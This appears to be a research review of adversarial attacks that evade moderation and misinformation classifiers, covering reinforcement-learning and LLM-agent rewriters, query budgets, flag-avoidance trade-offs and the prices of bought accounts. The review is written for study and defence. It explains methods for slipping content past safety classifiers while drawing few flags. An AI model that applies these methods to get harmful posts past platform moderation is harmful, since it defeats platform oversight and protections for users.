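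The fact-checking result is the most impressive, but it also depends the most on semantic similarity scores, which are unreliable. XARELLO's successful alterations in this task had an average semantic similarity of 0.80 in the untargeted test against BERT. Two word-replacing attacks in the InCrediblAE competition had slightly higher similarities on the same task, yet few of their examples kept their original meaning. Przybyła and colleagues didn't have people check XARELLO's fact-checking examples. The figure of 7.4 queries therefore covers only changing the classifier's verdict, and an evasion that also keeps the meaning could take far more.

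BODEGA also lets the attacker edit the whole input, which for fact checking includes both the claim and the evidence from Wikipedia. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people do tamper with Wikipedia. But someone posting a false claim would find it much harder to change a Wikipedia article than to reword their own post.

### Why long news articles are difficult

Adaptation barely improved XARELLO's attack on BERT's classification of partisan news. Its BODEGA score rose from 0.340 to 0.341, while BERT-ATTACK scored 0.601.

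News articles often fill the 512 tokens that the victim classifier can process, which gives XARELLO around 10,000 possible replacements at each step. In the adaptation phase, it can make only five replacements before starting again, and changing five words rarely changes the classifier's decision on a whole article. The agent therefore almost never receives the reward of 1 and has to learn mostly from small changes in the classifier's score. The attack phase then allows up to 250 replacements per episode, but the agent has never practised such long attacks. Przybyła and colleagues suggest including longer attempts in the adaptation phase.

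The agent can still learn from long texts if the victim changes its verdict after only a few edits. Against the weaker BiLSTM, adaptation raised the share of changed verdicts on news articles from 76% to 85% and reduced the number of queries from 446 to 256. On rumour threads, which are also long, the share rose from 54% to 97%.

### What the attacker learns

Przybyła and colleagues tracked how many steps XARELLO needed on the 400 texts that it never learned from. Over 20 epochs of training, the number fell about as much as it did on the adaptation texts. XARELLO had therefore evidently learned which kinds of edits work against its victim, rather than just memorising which edits worked on each text, which wouldn't help it with new posts. The improvement slowed towards the end of the 20 epochs, and a trial run with 50 epochs suggested that longer training would lead to memorisation.

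What XARELLO learned may not carry over to every future post, because the held-out texts came from the same collections as the adaptation texts and, for rumours, from the same news event. BODEGA set aside Twitter threads about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo for both development and testing. XARELLO adapted on one part of these threads and attacked another, so it may have learned some edits that work only for discussions of that event. Someone who spreads rumours about a new event each month would gain less from this adaptation.

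It's also unclear how many of the weaknesses are specific to one victim classifier. Any classifier trained to recognise propaganda will probably react to emotive words, so an attacker could learn to remove them whichever victim it trained against. To separate shared weaknesses from specific ones, researchers would need to train an attacker against one victim and test it on another.

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) used a similar approach in a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-written text. It trained a paraphrasing model to evade a detector called RADAR, and the model succeeded 95% of the time. A version trained with feedback from another detector evaded RADAR 65% of the time. The two versions also learned from different texts, so the gap isn't purely the effect of the detector. The RADAR-trained model also had success rates of 84% to 98%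 against three detectors it hadn't encountered in training. The attacker seems to have learned a good deal that works against detectors in general, with an extra advantage against its own target.

Przybyła and colleagues examined 67 successful alterations from XARELLO's targeted propaganda attack on BERT and found that the agent relied heavily on replacing word fragments. BERT splits less common words into pieces, and XARELLO can replace each piece separately. It changed "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically", "menace" to "meace" and "vocations" to "vassations". The researchers point out that readers rely strongly on the first and last letters of a word and may overlook such changes. Other edits were obvious, such as changing "to spread and worsen" to "to slow and badn".

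XARELLO also learned to replace emotive words with bland ones, often "new" or "big". It changed "that type of injustice" to "that type of work" and "his aggressive behaviour" to "his own behaviour". About half of these replacements made the sentence ungrammatical. The grammatical ones may change the correct label, because the propaganda task labels a sentence by its persuasive technique. If that technique was the use of the word "injustice", the altered sentence may no longer be propaganda, in which case the victim classifier's decision to pass it is correct.

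### Larger victims are not always harder to evade

GEMMA was the largest of XARELLO's three victims, and Przybyła and colleagues were surprised that it was easier to attack than BERT. They had noticed the same thing in BODEGA, which also included a GEMMA model with 7 billion parameters. The table lists the victims in order of size and gives the BODEGA score of the most successful targeted attack on each. A higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

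| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | GEMMA, 2 billion | GEMMA, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the most vulnerable in every task, but among the three language models, BERT was the hardest to attack in every task except partisan news. The difference was greatest in fact checking, where the larger GEMMA model classified ordinary texts more accurately than BERT, but the best attack on it scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that a smaller classifier may be the better choice where people are likely to attack it.

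The complete results give less support to this advice. In fact checking, BERT-ATTACK was the only attack that did clearly better against the GEMMA models than against BERT. Four of the other five word-replacing attacks scored lower against both GEMMA models than against BERT. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, got 64% of the non-credible texts past the BiLSTM and 27% past BERT, but only 8% past the smaller GEMMA and 3% past the larger one. The evidence is more consistent for rumours, where five of the six word-replacing attacks scored higher against both GEMMA models than against BERT. A defender has to worry about the strongest attack, so the warning about fact checking still holds, but the evidence for it comes from a single attack program.

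The researchers don't know why GEMMA's larger size didn't protect it. They say the datasets may have been too small for tuning such a large model, or very large models may have some more basic weakness. They also trained the two models differently, fully fine-tuning BERT but using a less resource-intensive method with reduced numerical precision for GEMMA.

Newer evidence suggests otherwise. In EvoHarmBench, Jian and colleagues attacked seven leading language models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six small open models based on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The attack succeeded with 80.3% of posts against the leading models and 91.2% against the small ones. Most of the difference came from abusive posts, for which the average success rates were 62.5% against the leading models and 95.3% against the small ones. For pornographic content, the rates were 91.7% and 93.4%.

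Size explains little of the variation within each group. The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had success rates of 92.2% and 91.2%, and the leading models ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. EvoHarmBench doesn't measure false positives, so a platform choosing between a small and a large classifier needs to run its own attacks on both, with thresholds set to give the same false positive rate.

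### The conditions behind the result

XARELLO's reward depends on the classifier's scores. If the classifier returned only verdicts, no replacement before the last one would be rewarded, and XARELLO would learn very little from an episode in which the verdict never changed.

An experiment with images suggests that confidence scores matter less to an attacker that can query the classifier without limit. In *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024) trained a reinforcement learning attacker against three traffic sign classifiers. It could change up to 32 pixels in an image, one at a time, with 8,192 possible changes at each step. In one setting the attacker saw only the predicted label, and in others it also saw some or all of the confidence scores. The scores helped early in training, but after about 24 hours the success rates were similar in all settings, at roughly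 74%, 73% and 83% for the three classifiers.

Applying this to XARELLO is risky for two reasons. The traffic-sign attacker was rewarded in every setting only for success and for the number of pixels changed, so it never depended on scores as much as XARELLO does. It also succeeded if the classifier chose any of 42 wrong signs, whereas someone evading moderation needs one particular verdict.

XARELLO also needs thousands of practice texts similar to the ones it will later alter, and unlimited access to query the victim classifier on them. Its average of 7.4 queries excludes this preparation.

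Finally, the victim classifier must not change between the adaptation phase and the attack phase. XARELLO learns from rewards collected during adaptation and stops learning during the attack. If the platform retrained its classifier in between, some of the Q-values would describe weaknesses that the new version might not have. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the value of experience in practice depends on how well the people spreading misinformation retain it and how often the platform updates its model. They consider their assumptions much less demanding than white-box access, and think a platform is more likely to let someone send 5 similar messages in a row than 133. That comparison holds for the attack phase, but an attacker has to complete the adaptation phase first.

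### Trained attackers in 2025 and 2026

Later attackers need less information from the victim and make larger changes to the text. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) objects that XARELLO isn't realistic for commercial systems, which may show only a verdict, limit the number of queries and charge for each one. Its attack uses the victim's decisions as feedback for two language-model agents. One agent rewrites a false claim, and the other studies the failed attempts and improves the first one's instructions. With a limit of about 10 queries per claim, the attack fooled four fact-checking systems, two of them commercial, 46.92% of the time on average, compared with 26.56% for the best older attack. Unlike XARELLO, CAMOUFLAGE has no separate adaptation phase and learns from its failures on the current claim.

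EvoHarmBench is closer to XARELLO because its attacker learns something reusable. Jian and colleagues began with 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them, and sorted them into 229 clusters with similar content and disguises. The attacker develops one written strategy for each cluster. In each of 12 rounds, a language model rewrites the cluster's posts according to the strategy, and the victim classifier classifies them. The attacker then analyses why some rewrites failed and proposes a revised strategy, which it adopts only if the cluster's overall score improves.

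This attack stores what it learns as instructions that a person could read and pass on, rather than in a neural network as XARELLO does. The attacker also needs only the classifier's verdicts, and its rewrites can use homophones, metaphors or slang, while XARELLO can only swap tokens. Success rates rose mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Averaged over the leading models, 139 of the 229 clusters ended with a success rate above 80%, so a single strategy often worked for a whole family of posts. The strategies also remained partly effective against classifiers that they had not been developed against.

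Training the small models on moderation data from real platforms hardly helped. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model but rose slightly against the other two. Jian and colleagues conclude that training on known violations doesn't prepare a classifier for an attacker who keeps revising.

EvoHarmBench's success rates aren't directly comparable with XARELLO's. EvoHarmBench scores a strategy on the same posts used to develop it, whereas XARELLO was tested on new texts. It also counts every readable rewrite that passes as a success, even if the victim would have missed the original post. The 80.3% therefore partly reflects how much the leading models miss even without rewriting.

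*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated hate speech experiments that Shen and colleagues published in 2025. In some of these, the attacker altered hateful texts to mislead a detector, sometimes after first training a private copy of it. The new experiments confirmed the overall findings, although the original results seem to have been slightly too high because of bias in the datasets. OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted the altered texts slightly better than its predecessor.

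Reinforcement learning has become a common way to train language models to evade detectors of AI-written text. *StealthRL* (2026) and *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) both use a method called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of texts and learns from how each one's reward compares with the rest of the group, so no second network is needed to estimate future rewards. Training raised the Team DArgk attacker's evasion rate from 1.5% to 98.5% against the detector used in training. The attacker succeeded mainly by writing in simpler language, which it could do with any text without searching for influential words.

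## Counting queries as a cost

The same attack can appear to need few or many queries, depending on how researchers measure it. They can average over every post the attacker tried or only over the posts that got past the classifier. They can also limit the number of queries or let the attacker continue until it succeeds or stops without succeeding.

### Three averages from one attack

Suppose an attacker tries ten posts, with a budget of 50 queries for each. Four get through, after 5, 10, 15 and 30 queries, and the other six still fail after 50.

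| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per attempted post | 360 / 10 | 36 |
| Queries per post, successes only | 60 / 4 | 15 |
| Queries per success | 360 / 4 | 90 |

The successes-only average leaves out 300 of the 360 queries. It would suit an attacker who knew in advance which posts would get through. Queries per success includes the cost of the failures, and anyone can calculate it from published averages:

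queries per success = queries per attempted post / success rate.

BODEGA averages queries over all texts, including the failures, so an attack's average can be low simply because it stops early without changing the verdict. On propaganda, BAE, an attack that replaces and inserts words predicted by BERT, used 33 queries per sentence, while BERT-ATTACK used 76. But BAE changed only 21% of the verdicts, compared with 72% for BERT-ATTACK, so BAE needed about 159 queries per changed verdict and BERT-ATTACK about 106.

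Dividing by the success rate doesn't help with SCPN, the paraphrasing program whose output had almost nothing in common with the original articles. SCPN tries one paraphrase after another without using the victim's scores, so it needed between 11 and 12 queries on average in every task, whether the text was a single sentence or a long article. On partisan news, that comes to 14 queries per changed verdict, compared with about 1,010 for BERT-ATTACK. The cost of a successful evasion also depends on how many of the altered posts kept their meaning:

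queries per successful evasion = queries per attempted post / (share of verdicts changed × share of those texts that kept their meaning).

If one in a hundred of SCPN's successful articles had kept its meaning, each successful evasion would have cost about 1,430 queries.

Researchers also have to specify which queries a count covers. XARELLO's figure of 7.4 queries per text excludes its adaptation phase. Spreading that phase over the roughly 400 fact-checking texts it attacked would add as many as 4,000 queries per text.

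### TREPAT and a budget of 50 queries

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* introduced TREPAT for attackers who can't send hundreds of queries. TREPAT splits a text into sentences or phrases and prompts a language model for five rewordings of each. A rewording often changes more than necessary, so TREPAT breaks it into separate edits, such as "rise of" to "surge in" and "discontent" to "unease". It tries these edits on the original text, keeps the five versions that lower the target classifier's score most, and adds further edits to them until the classifier's verdict changes. A variant, TREPAT-simple, submits the rewordings whole.

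The researchers set a budget of 50 queries per text. Platforms don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but the researchers cite estimates of 10 to 100 a day from the help pages of posting tools such as Buffer. These estimates give a sensible order of magnitude, but the match is loose because a daily limit covers everything an account posts, while the budget restarts with each text. An account limited to 50 posts a day could use the full budget on one text each day, but it could also continue with the same text the next day, beyond the 50-query budget.

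Older attacks depend heavily on how many queries they are allowed. Against BERT on partisan news, BERT-ATTACK had a BODEGA score of 0.60 with about 648 queries per article. With a limit of 50 queries, it scored zero and changed no verdicts in 400 articles. It starts by ranking the words by influence, which takes one query per word. The articles average 709 words, so it ran out of queries before finishing the ranking.

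To check how much this first step mattered, the researchers wrote a version that skips the ranking and attacks words in random order. It changed 11% of the verdicts on news articles within 50 queries. On fact checking, where the texts average 41 words and the ranking takes fewer queries, the random version changed 17% of the verdicts, compared with 31% for the original.

The table shows the share of BERT's verdicts that each attack changed within the 50-query budget, followed by the number of queries per changed verdict.

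| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT-simple | TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6%, 117 queries | 56.3%, 46 queries | 38.7%, 72 queries |
| Fact checking | 30.9%, 151 queries | 64.4%, 39 queries | 44.4%, 76 queries |
| Rumours | 5.3%, 924 queries | 17.1%, 260 queries | 14.2%, 319 queries |
| Partisan news | 0%, no successes | 30.0%, 127 queries | 18.5%, 239 queries |

For fact checking, TREPAT-simple used an average of 25.3 queries per text and changed 64.4% of the verdicts, so it needed 25.3 / 0.644, or about 39, queries per changed verdict. BERT-ATTACK used 46.6 queries per text and changed 30.9% of the verdicts, so it needed about 151. TREPAT-simple was therefore almost four times as efficient per changed verdict, although the averages per text differ by less than a factor of two.

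TREPAT-simple needs fewer queries than TREPAT partly because it changes the text more. On propaganda, its successful alterations had a semantic similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for TREPAT. It succeeded more often than TREPAT but had a lower BODEGA score. These figures are all for untargeted attacks, so they include harmless texts that the attack caused BERT to flag. The 39 queries are therefore best read as a lower limit on the number needed for a successful evasion. If readers found that only half of the altered texts had kept their meaning, the number would rise to about 79.

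The researchers repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, averaging the BODEGA scores over all victims and tasks. Both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the older attacks at the three lower limits. BeamAttack, the TextTrojaners team's program, was designed for unlimited queries and showed its advantage only at 250. The comparison may favour TREPAT, because the researchers only reduced BeamAttack's search settings and expect that better tuning would help it and other older attacks. Still, the query limit clearly affects which attack looks strongest, so a platform that allows ten attempts should test against different attackers from one that allows several hundred.

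### Attempts that the budget cuts short

When an attacker uses up the budget of 50 queries without success, the researcher learns only that the post would have taken more than 50, if it could have got through at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The same problem arises in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end and their survival times are unknown.

BERT-ATTACK averaged exactly 50 queries on news articles because every attempt stopped at the 50-query limit. A platform can't use this average to estimate how many queries an article would really take.

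Attempts can also fail because the program has no replacements left to try, in which case more queries wouldn't help. BODEGA has no query budget, so attacks in it fail this way. Studies with a budget should report the two kinds of failure separately, because an attacker willing to make more queries could turn some of the censored failures into successes.

Censoring also makes it possible to estimate how many queries TREPAT-simple's successful attacks needed. On fact checking, they took about 12 queries on average if every failed attack used the full 50, and more if some failed attacks ended sooner. The same calculation gives at least 39 queries for BERT-ATTACK, which is close to the average number of words in the texts, as expected for an attack that starts with one query per word.

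A lower query limit can make an attack look more efficient. Against BERT on rumours, BERT-ATTACK changed 44% of the verdicts when it had no limit, using about 1,760 queries per changed verdict. With the limit of 50, it changed only 5% of the verdicts but used 924 queries per changed verdict. The limit stopped it from using hundreds of queries on difficult threads, so its few successes came from the easiest ones. On fact checking, the number of queries per changed verdict fell from 191 to 151, while the success rate dropped from 77% to 31%. Queries per changed verdict can therefore be compared only between attacks with the same limit, and only alongside the success rate.

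Censoring does no harm only if every query has the same chance *h* of success. The best estimate of *h* is then the number of successes divided by all the queries sent, including those from attempts that the budget cut short. Queries per success therefore estimates 1/*h*, the average number an attacker would need without a limit. In real attacks, the chance of success varies between queries. BERT-ATTACK can hardly succeed while it is still ranking words, and the posts that remain after the easy ones have got through are harder than average.

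A better way to report the results is a curve showing the share of posts that have got through after each number of queries, up to the budget. A platform can read off the share for its own query limit. The curve also shows the median number of queries needed, if at least half of the posts get through. On fact checking, TREPAT-simple's median is below 50 queries, but BERT-ATTACK's is unknown because more than two thirds of its attempts failed.

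If the query budget differs between posts, counting every unfinished attempt as a failure underestimates the attack's success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 posts get through within 10 queries, and 40 of the remaining 80 then run out of queries. Of the 40 still under attack, 10 get through within the next 10 queries. A simple count gives a success rate of 30% after 20 queries. The Kaplan–Meier method, from survival statistics, multiplies the share of posts still blocked at each stage, counting only those still under attack. This gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the estimated success rate is 40%. The estimate assumes that the posts that ran out of queries early were no harder or easier than the others.

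### What one query reveals

TREPAT receives the victim classifier's score after every query, whereas someone whose post a platform has blocked normally sees only the decision. The researchers deliberately kept this reliance on scores so that services could use the program to test their own classifiers but attackers couldn't easily use it against them. The limit of 50 queries is therefore realistic, but each query provides more information than a real attacker would normally get.

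*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how many queries it can take to make up for not having a classifier's scores. The attack uses only the classifier's verdicts to look for the few words on which a verdict depends. It keeps a candidate group of words fixed, hides some of the others at random, and records how often the verdict stays the same. For the film review "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone didn't hold the verdict steady, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. The attack then replaces these words with near-synonyms.

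Each query in this search gives only a yes or no, so the attacker has to estimate a percentage from repeated trials. If the verdict stays the same 80% of the time, 25 queries give an estimate with a standard error of 8 percentage points. An attacker with score feedback needs only one query to see the effect of hiding a word. PivotAttack saves queries by concentrating on the most promising groups and reserving part of the budget for the replacements. Liang and colleagues compared it with seven earlier attacks at a limit of 100 queries and found that it combined high success rates with small changes to the text.

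PivotAttack also drops a text at the start if hiding random words almost never changes the verdict, which leaves the rest of the query budget unused. This is sensible for an attacker with many posts to choose from, but it lowers the average number of queries per attempted post. The success rate has to count the dropped texts as failures, or the attack will appear to need fewer queries and succeed more often than it does.

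Other attacks with decision feedback keep going after they have succeeded. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue for small query budgets because queries can cost money and a large number of similar texts may expose the attacker. Their attack first replaces random words with synonyms until the verdict changes, which usually damages the text more than necessary. It then spends the rest of the budget improving the text by trying different synonyms and restoring original words. To decide whether a new version is worth a query, it uses a formula based on text quality and on which positions have helped to change the verdict before.

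LBA stops only when its budget runs out, so the researcher largely sets its query count, and the quality of the final text varies instead. Comparing LBA with an attack that stops at the first changed verdict requires two counts for LBA, one for the first success and one for the version it finally submits. The first count would matter to an attacker who only wants to get past the classifier, and the second to one who also needs a readable post.

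### Rewriting agents with ten queries

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) combines decision feedback with a budget of only 10 queries. It uses the same two agents as CAMOUFLAGE (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), a rewriter and a second agent that revises the rewriter's instructions. The two papers also report identical success rates, so they count as one experiment.

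The agents attacked four systems that compare political claims with evidence. Verifact and ICL are research systems that search the web and use language models from 2024. Perplexity is a commercial service with live web search, and ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words. The success rates cover only claims that the system classified correctly before the attack. "Fixed instructions" means that the second agent doesn't revise the instructions.

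| System | Best older attack | Agent with fixed instructions | Both agents | Queries per success, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | 16 to 25 |
| ICL | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | 24 to 33 |
| Perplexity | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | 41 to 50 |
| ClaimBuster | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | 1 to 10 |

The ranges in the last column come from the 10-query budget. A failure uses all 10 queries and a success uses between 1 and 10, which sets the lower and upper limits on the total. Even with such a small budget, Perplexity took about twice as many queries to mislead as Verifact.

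CAMOUFLAGE's average success rate is 46.92% with ClaimBuster included and about 30% without it. ClaimBuster often returned a verdict of not enough information for a rewritten claim, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. Whether such a claim would get through in practice depends on what a platform does with undecided cases.

The agents also outperformed the older attacks partly because they had better access. The older attacks need scores, which the four systems don't provide, so the researchers trained a substitute classifier and ran these attacks against it. The agents queried the real systems directly. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is asymmetric, but argue that most of the gap comes from rewriting whole sentences, because an agent with fixed instructions still did much better than the older attacks. But that agent also had direct access, and could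 try up to 10 rewrites on the real system and keep whichever worked. A fairer test would give the same access to word-replacing attacks that need only decisions, such as PivotAttack or LBA.

The meaning checks also leave some doubt about the successes. A rewrite had to pass two similarity thresholds and two checks by language models. People helped set the thresholds but didn't review the successful rewrites. Those rewrites often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", which weaken a claim, so the correct label may have changed in some cases.

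The agents found 60% to 75% of their successes within four queries. The share would have been about 45% if every query had had the same chance of success. Bethany and colleagues conclude that allowing more than 10 queries would raise the success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but the 2025 paper had concluded from the same results that a larger query budget could raise it further. All unsuccessful attempts stopped at 10 queries, so we can't tell from the data which prediction is right.

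### The smallest number that could be enough

An experiment measures how many queries one particular attack needs, and a better attack might need fewer. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, define a measure that doesn't depend on which attack is used. They start from the highest error rate that an attacker with full knowledge could cause by making small changes to the inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker could reach at least half of that rate, with a probability of at least 99%. For example, if an attacker with full knowledge could cause an error rate of 20%, the attacker making queries has to reach at least 10%.

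This attacker has unlimited computing power, sees the classifier's decisions, and knows everything about how the classifier learns except which examples it was trained on. The attacker uses its queries to find out which of the many possible classifiers it is facing. It must then alter all inputs without further access to the classifier, so the query count is closer to a measure of XARELLO's adaptation phase than of the attack on a single post. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries needed for a single given input as another reasonable definition.

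The paper's main theorem gives a lower limit on the query complexity, the number of queries an attacker needs. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, cases. If no single plan for altering the inputs works against more than 1 in 1,024 of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs about 10 queries to choose one that works. A classifier is therefore harder to attack if its decisions depend strongly on the particular examples it was trained on.

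Głuch and Urbanke apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. On a simple artificial task, the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each example affects only nearby decisions, so what the attacker learns about one region is little use elsewhere.

These proofs concern numerical inputs and don't provide a minimum number of queries for the text classifiers in BODEGA. Experiments can show that a certain number of queries is enough, but one attack's failure doesn't show that more are needed. With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK failed on all 400 news articles, but TREPAT-simple changed BERT's verdict on 120 of them.

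## Rejected posts, accounts, labour and money as costs

A query count gives equal weight to posts that the platform publishes and posts that it blocks. But a user can publish a great many posts without attracting attention, while a blocked post may bring a strike, a restriction or the loss of the account. An attack that needs 300 queries can therefore put the attacker's accounts at greater risk than one that needs 3,000, if the classifier flags most of the 300 and few of the 3,000.

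Debenedetti and colleagues proposed counting the two kinds of query separately and giving each its own price:

cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*<sub>0</sub> + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>.

*Q*<sub>total</sub> is the number of all queries, and *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number that the classifier labels as rule-breaking. Every query has a base cost *c*<sub>0</sub>, which covers items such as bandwidth, data processing and the wait when a platform slows down a busy account. Each flagged query has an additional cost, *c*<sub>flagged</sub>. If a company sells access to its classifier for a fixed fee and imposes no penalties, *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is zero and the formula reduces to a query count. On a social network, *c*<sub>flagged</sub> is much larger than *c*<sub>0</sub>, and the ratio between the two determines which attack has the lowest total cost.

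The text attacks in BODEGA look worse by this measure. A targeted attack usually stops at the first version that passes, so the classifier flags nearly every query except the last. On fact checking against BERT, XARELLO's 8.1 queries per claim therefore include about 7 flags, while BERT-ATTACK incurs roughly 330 flags per success. Debenedetti and colleagues make the same point about image attacks that use the classifier's scores. These attacks start from the forbidden original, and typically every query is flagged until one succeeds.

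### How many queries the classifier flags

The measurements in the 2023 paper come from image attacks with decision feedback. The main target was ResNet-50, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Most ImageNet photographs show nothing that a platform would forbid, so the researchers treated each photograph's own category as forbidden. A query counted as flagged if the classifier still put the altered photograph in that category.

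These attacks look for the smallest alteration that changes the verdict. The table gives the median number of queries they needed to bring the alteration down to a fixed size. "Overall" refers to the change across the whole image, and "largest" to the biggest change to any one pixel value.

| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
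| Boundary | Overall | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Overall | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Overall | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest | 328 | 244 | 74% |

In every case, the classifier flagged about half of the queries or more. OPT made more than twice as many queries as Boundary but received only 29% more flags. Still, attacks that needed fewer queries also received fewer flags, so the attacks rank in the same order by either count, and years of work on reducing total queries had also reduced flags.

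The remaining numbers of flags are still high for anyone who could lose an account. Debenedetti and colleagues stopped their attacks at 1,000 flags per image because they thought a higher limit would be unrealistic against any system that monitors queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, describes even a few hundred flags as plenty to alert a platform, which can then limit how often the account posts, block it or bring in a human reviewer.

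### When it pays to swap flags for harmless posts

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several of these attacks to trigger fewer flags by making more unflagged queries. This trade-off varied greatly. The version of HopSkipJump that triggered the fewest flags reduced them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, depending on the dataset, but multiplied the unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400.

The formula shows when that is worthwhile. On ImageNet, the redesigned attack cut flags by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,419 times as many unflagged queries. Applying these factors to the medians in the table gives the following costs, in units of *c*<sub>0</sub>.

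| | Original HopSkipJump | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged queries | 953 | 611 |
| Unflagged queries | 799 | about 1,134,000 |
| Cost if a flag costs 1,000 × *c*<sub>0</sub> | 0.95 million | 1.75 million |
| Cost if a flag costs 10,000 × *c*<sub>0</sub> | 9.5 million | 7.2 million |

The redesigned attack avoids 342 flags and makes about 1,132,000 more queries in total. It breaks even when

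*c*<sub>flagged</sub> / *c*<sub>0</sub> = 1,132,000 / 342 ≈ 3,300.

Debenedetti and colleagues put the necessary ratio at about 1,000. That is a reasonable order of magnitude for all their datasets together, since the most favourable ends of the two ranges (1.8 times fewer flags, 350 times as many unflagged queries) would give about 660. On ImageNet alone, however, the attacker would need a ratio about three times the paper's figure.

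The break-even point also depends on which attack is used for comparison. A redesigned version of OPT cut its flags from 4,975 to 686 but made about 350 times as many unflagged queries, so it beats the original OPT once a flag costs about 390 times as much as an ordinary query. However, an attacker who cared about costs would use HopSkipJump instead of the original OPT. The redesigned version saves only 267 flags compared with HopSkipJump, and beats it only once a flag costs about 6,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

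The trade-off was much better for RayS. One redesigned version reduced flags from 244 to 103 but increased unflagged queries from 84 to about 287, which lowers the total cost even if a flag adds only half the base cost of a query. Another version reduced flags by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged queries by 8%, so it was cheaper however much a flag costs. A tester who reports only the original attack's total query count may therefore miss a version that is much cheaper against a real platform. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing both the flagged and unflagged counts so that readers can apply their own costs.

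### How much worse a flag is than an ordinary post

The researchers estimated the ratio for real platforms from published rules. Under the 2023 Meta policy they cite, an account could not post for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guessed meant five to ten. They assumed that new accounts are an attacker's main expense and that an attack should take no more than a few days. On that basis, one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. The break-even point of 3,300 lies inside this range, so it is unclear from these figures whether the redesigned HopSkipJump would be worth using.

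Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that an attack designed only to avoid flags treats unflagged posts as if they used no resources. They give an example for X (formerly Twitter) in which an attacker makes a million unflagged posts and 100 flagged ones. If the platform suspends an account after 10 violations, the flagged posts use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account whenever the current one reaches its limit of 2,400 posts a day, the unflagged posts use up about 400 accounts, roughly 40 times as many.

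In this example, one account allows either 10 flags or 2,400 unflagged posts, so a flag is equivalent to only 240 unflagged posts, far below the estimate of 1,000 to 10,000. The difference arises because an attacker who waits until the next day can use the same account again. Ten accounts reused this way could send the million posts in about six weeks. Each would send about 100,000 unflagged posts and collect 10 flags, a ratio of 10,000. The ratio therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait as well as on the platform's rules.

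Salmani and colleagues built attacks that can be tuned to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an ordinary one, and compared them with the original attacks at the same total cost. When a flag cost twice as much as an ordinary query, accounting for the difference hardly helped. In one test, HopSkipJump's median alteration shrank from 2.24 to 2.13. When a flag cost 1,000 times as much, it shrank from 23.72 to 12.28. A researcher can use a plain query count when penalties are mild, but it is badly misleading when they are severe.

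### What an account costs

How much money a flag costs an attacker depends on the price of a replacement account. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents, and the sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day.

Many platforms have since begun to require phone verification, usually by texting a code to the new user's phone. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of getting around this check on more than 500 platforms. The platform averages in the table below come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which covers the year to July 2025.

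| What the seller offers | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter account | 2012–13 | $0.01 to $0.20, median $0.04 |
| Facebook account without phone verification | 2012–13 | $0.10 |
| Facebook account with phone verification | 2012–13 | $0.45 to $1.50 |
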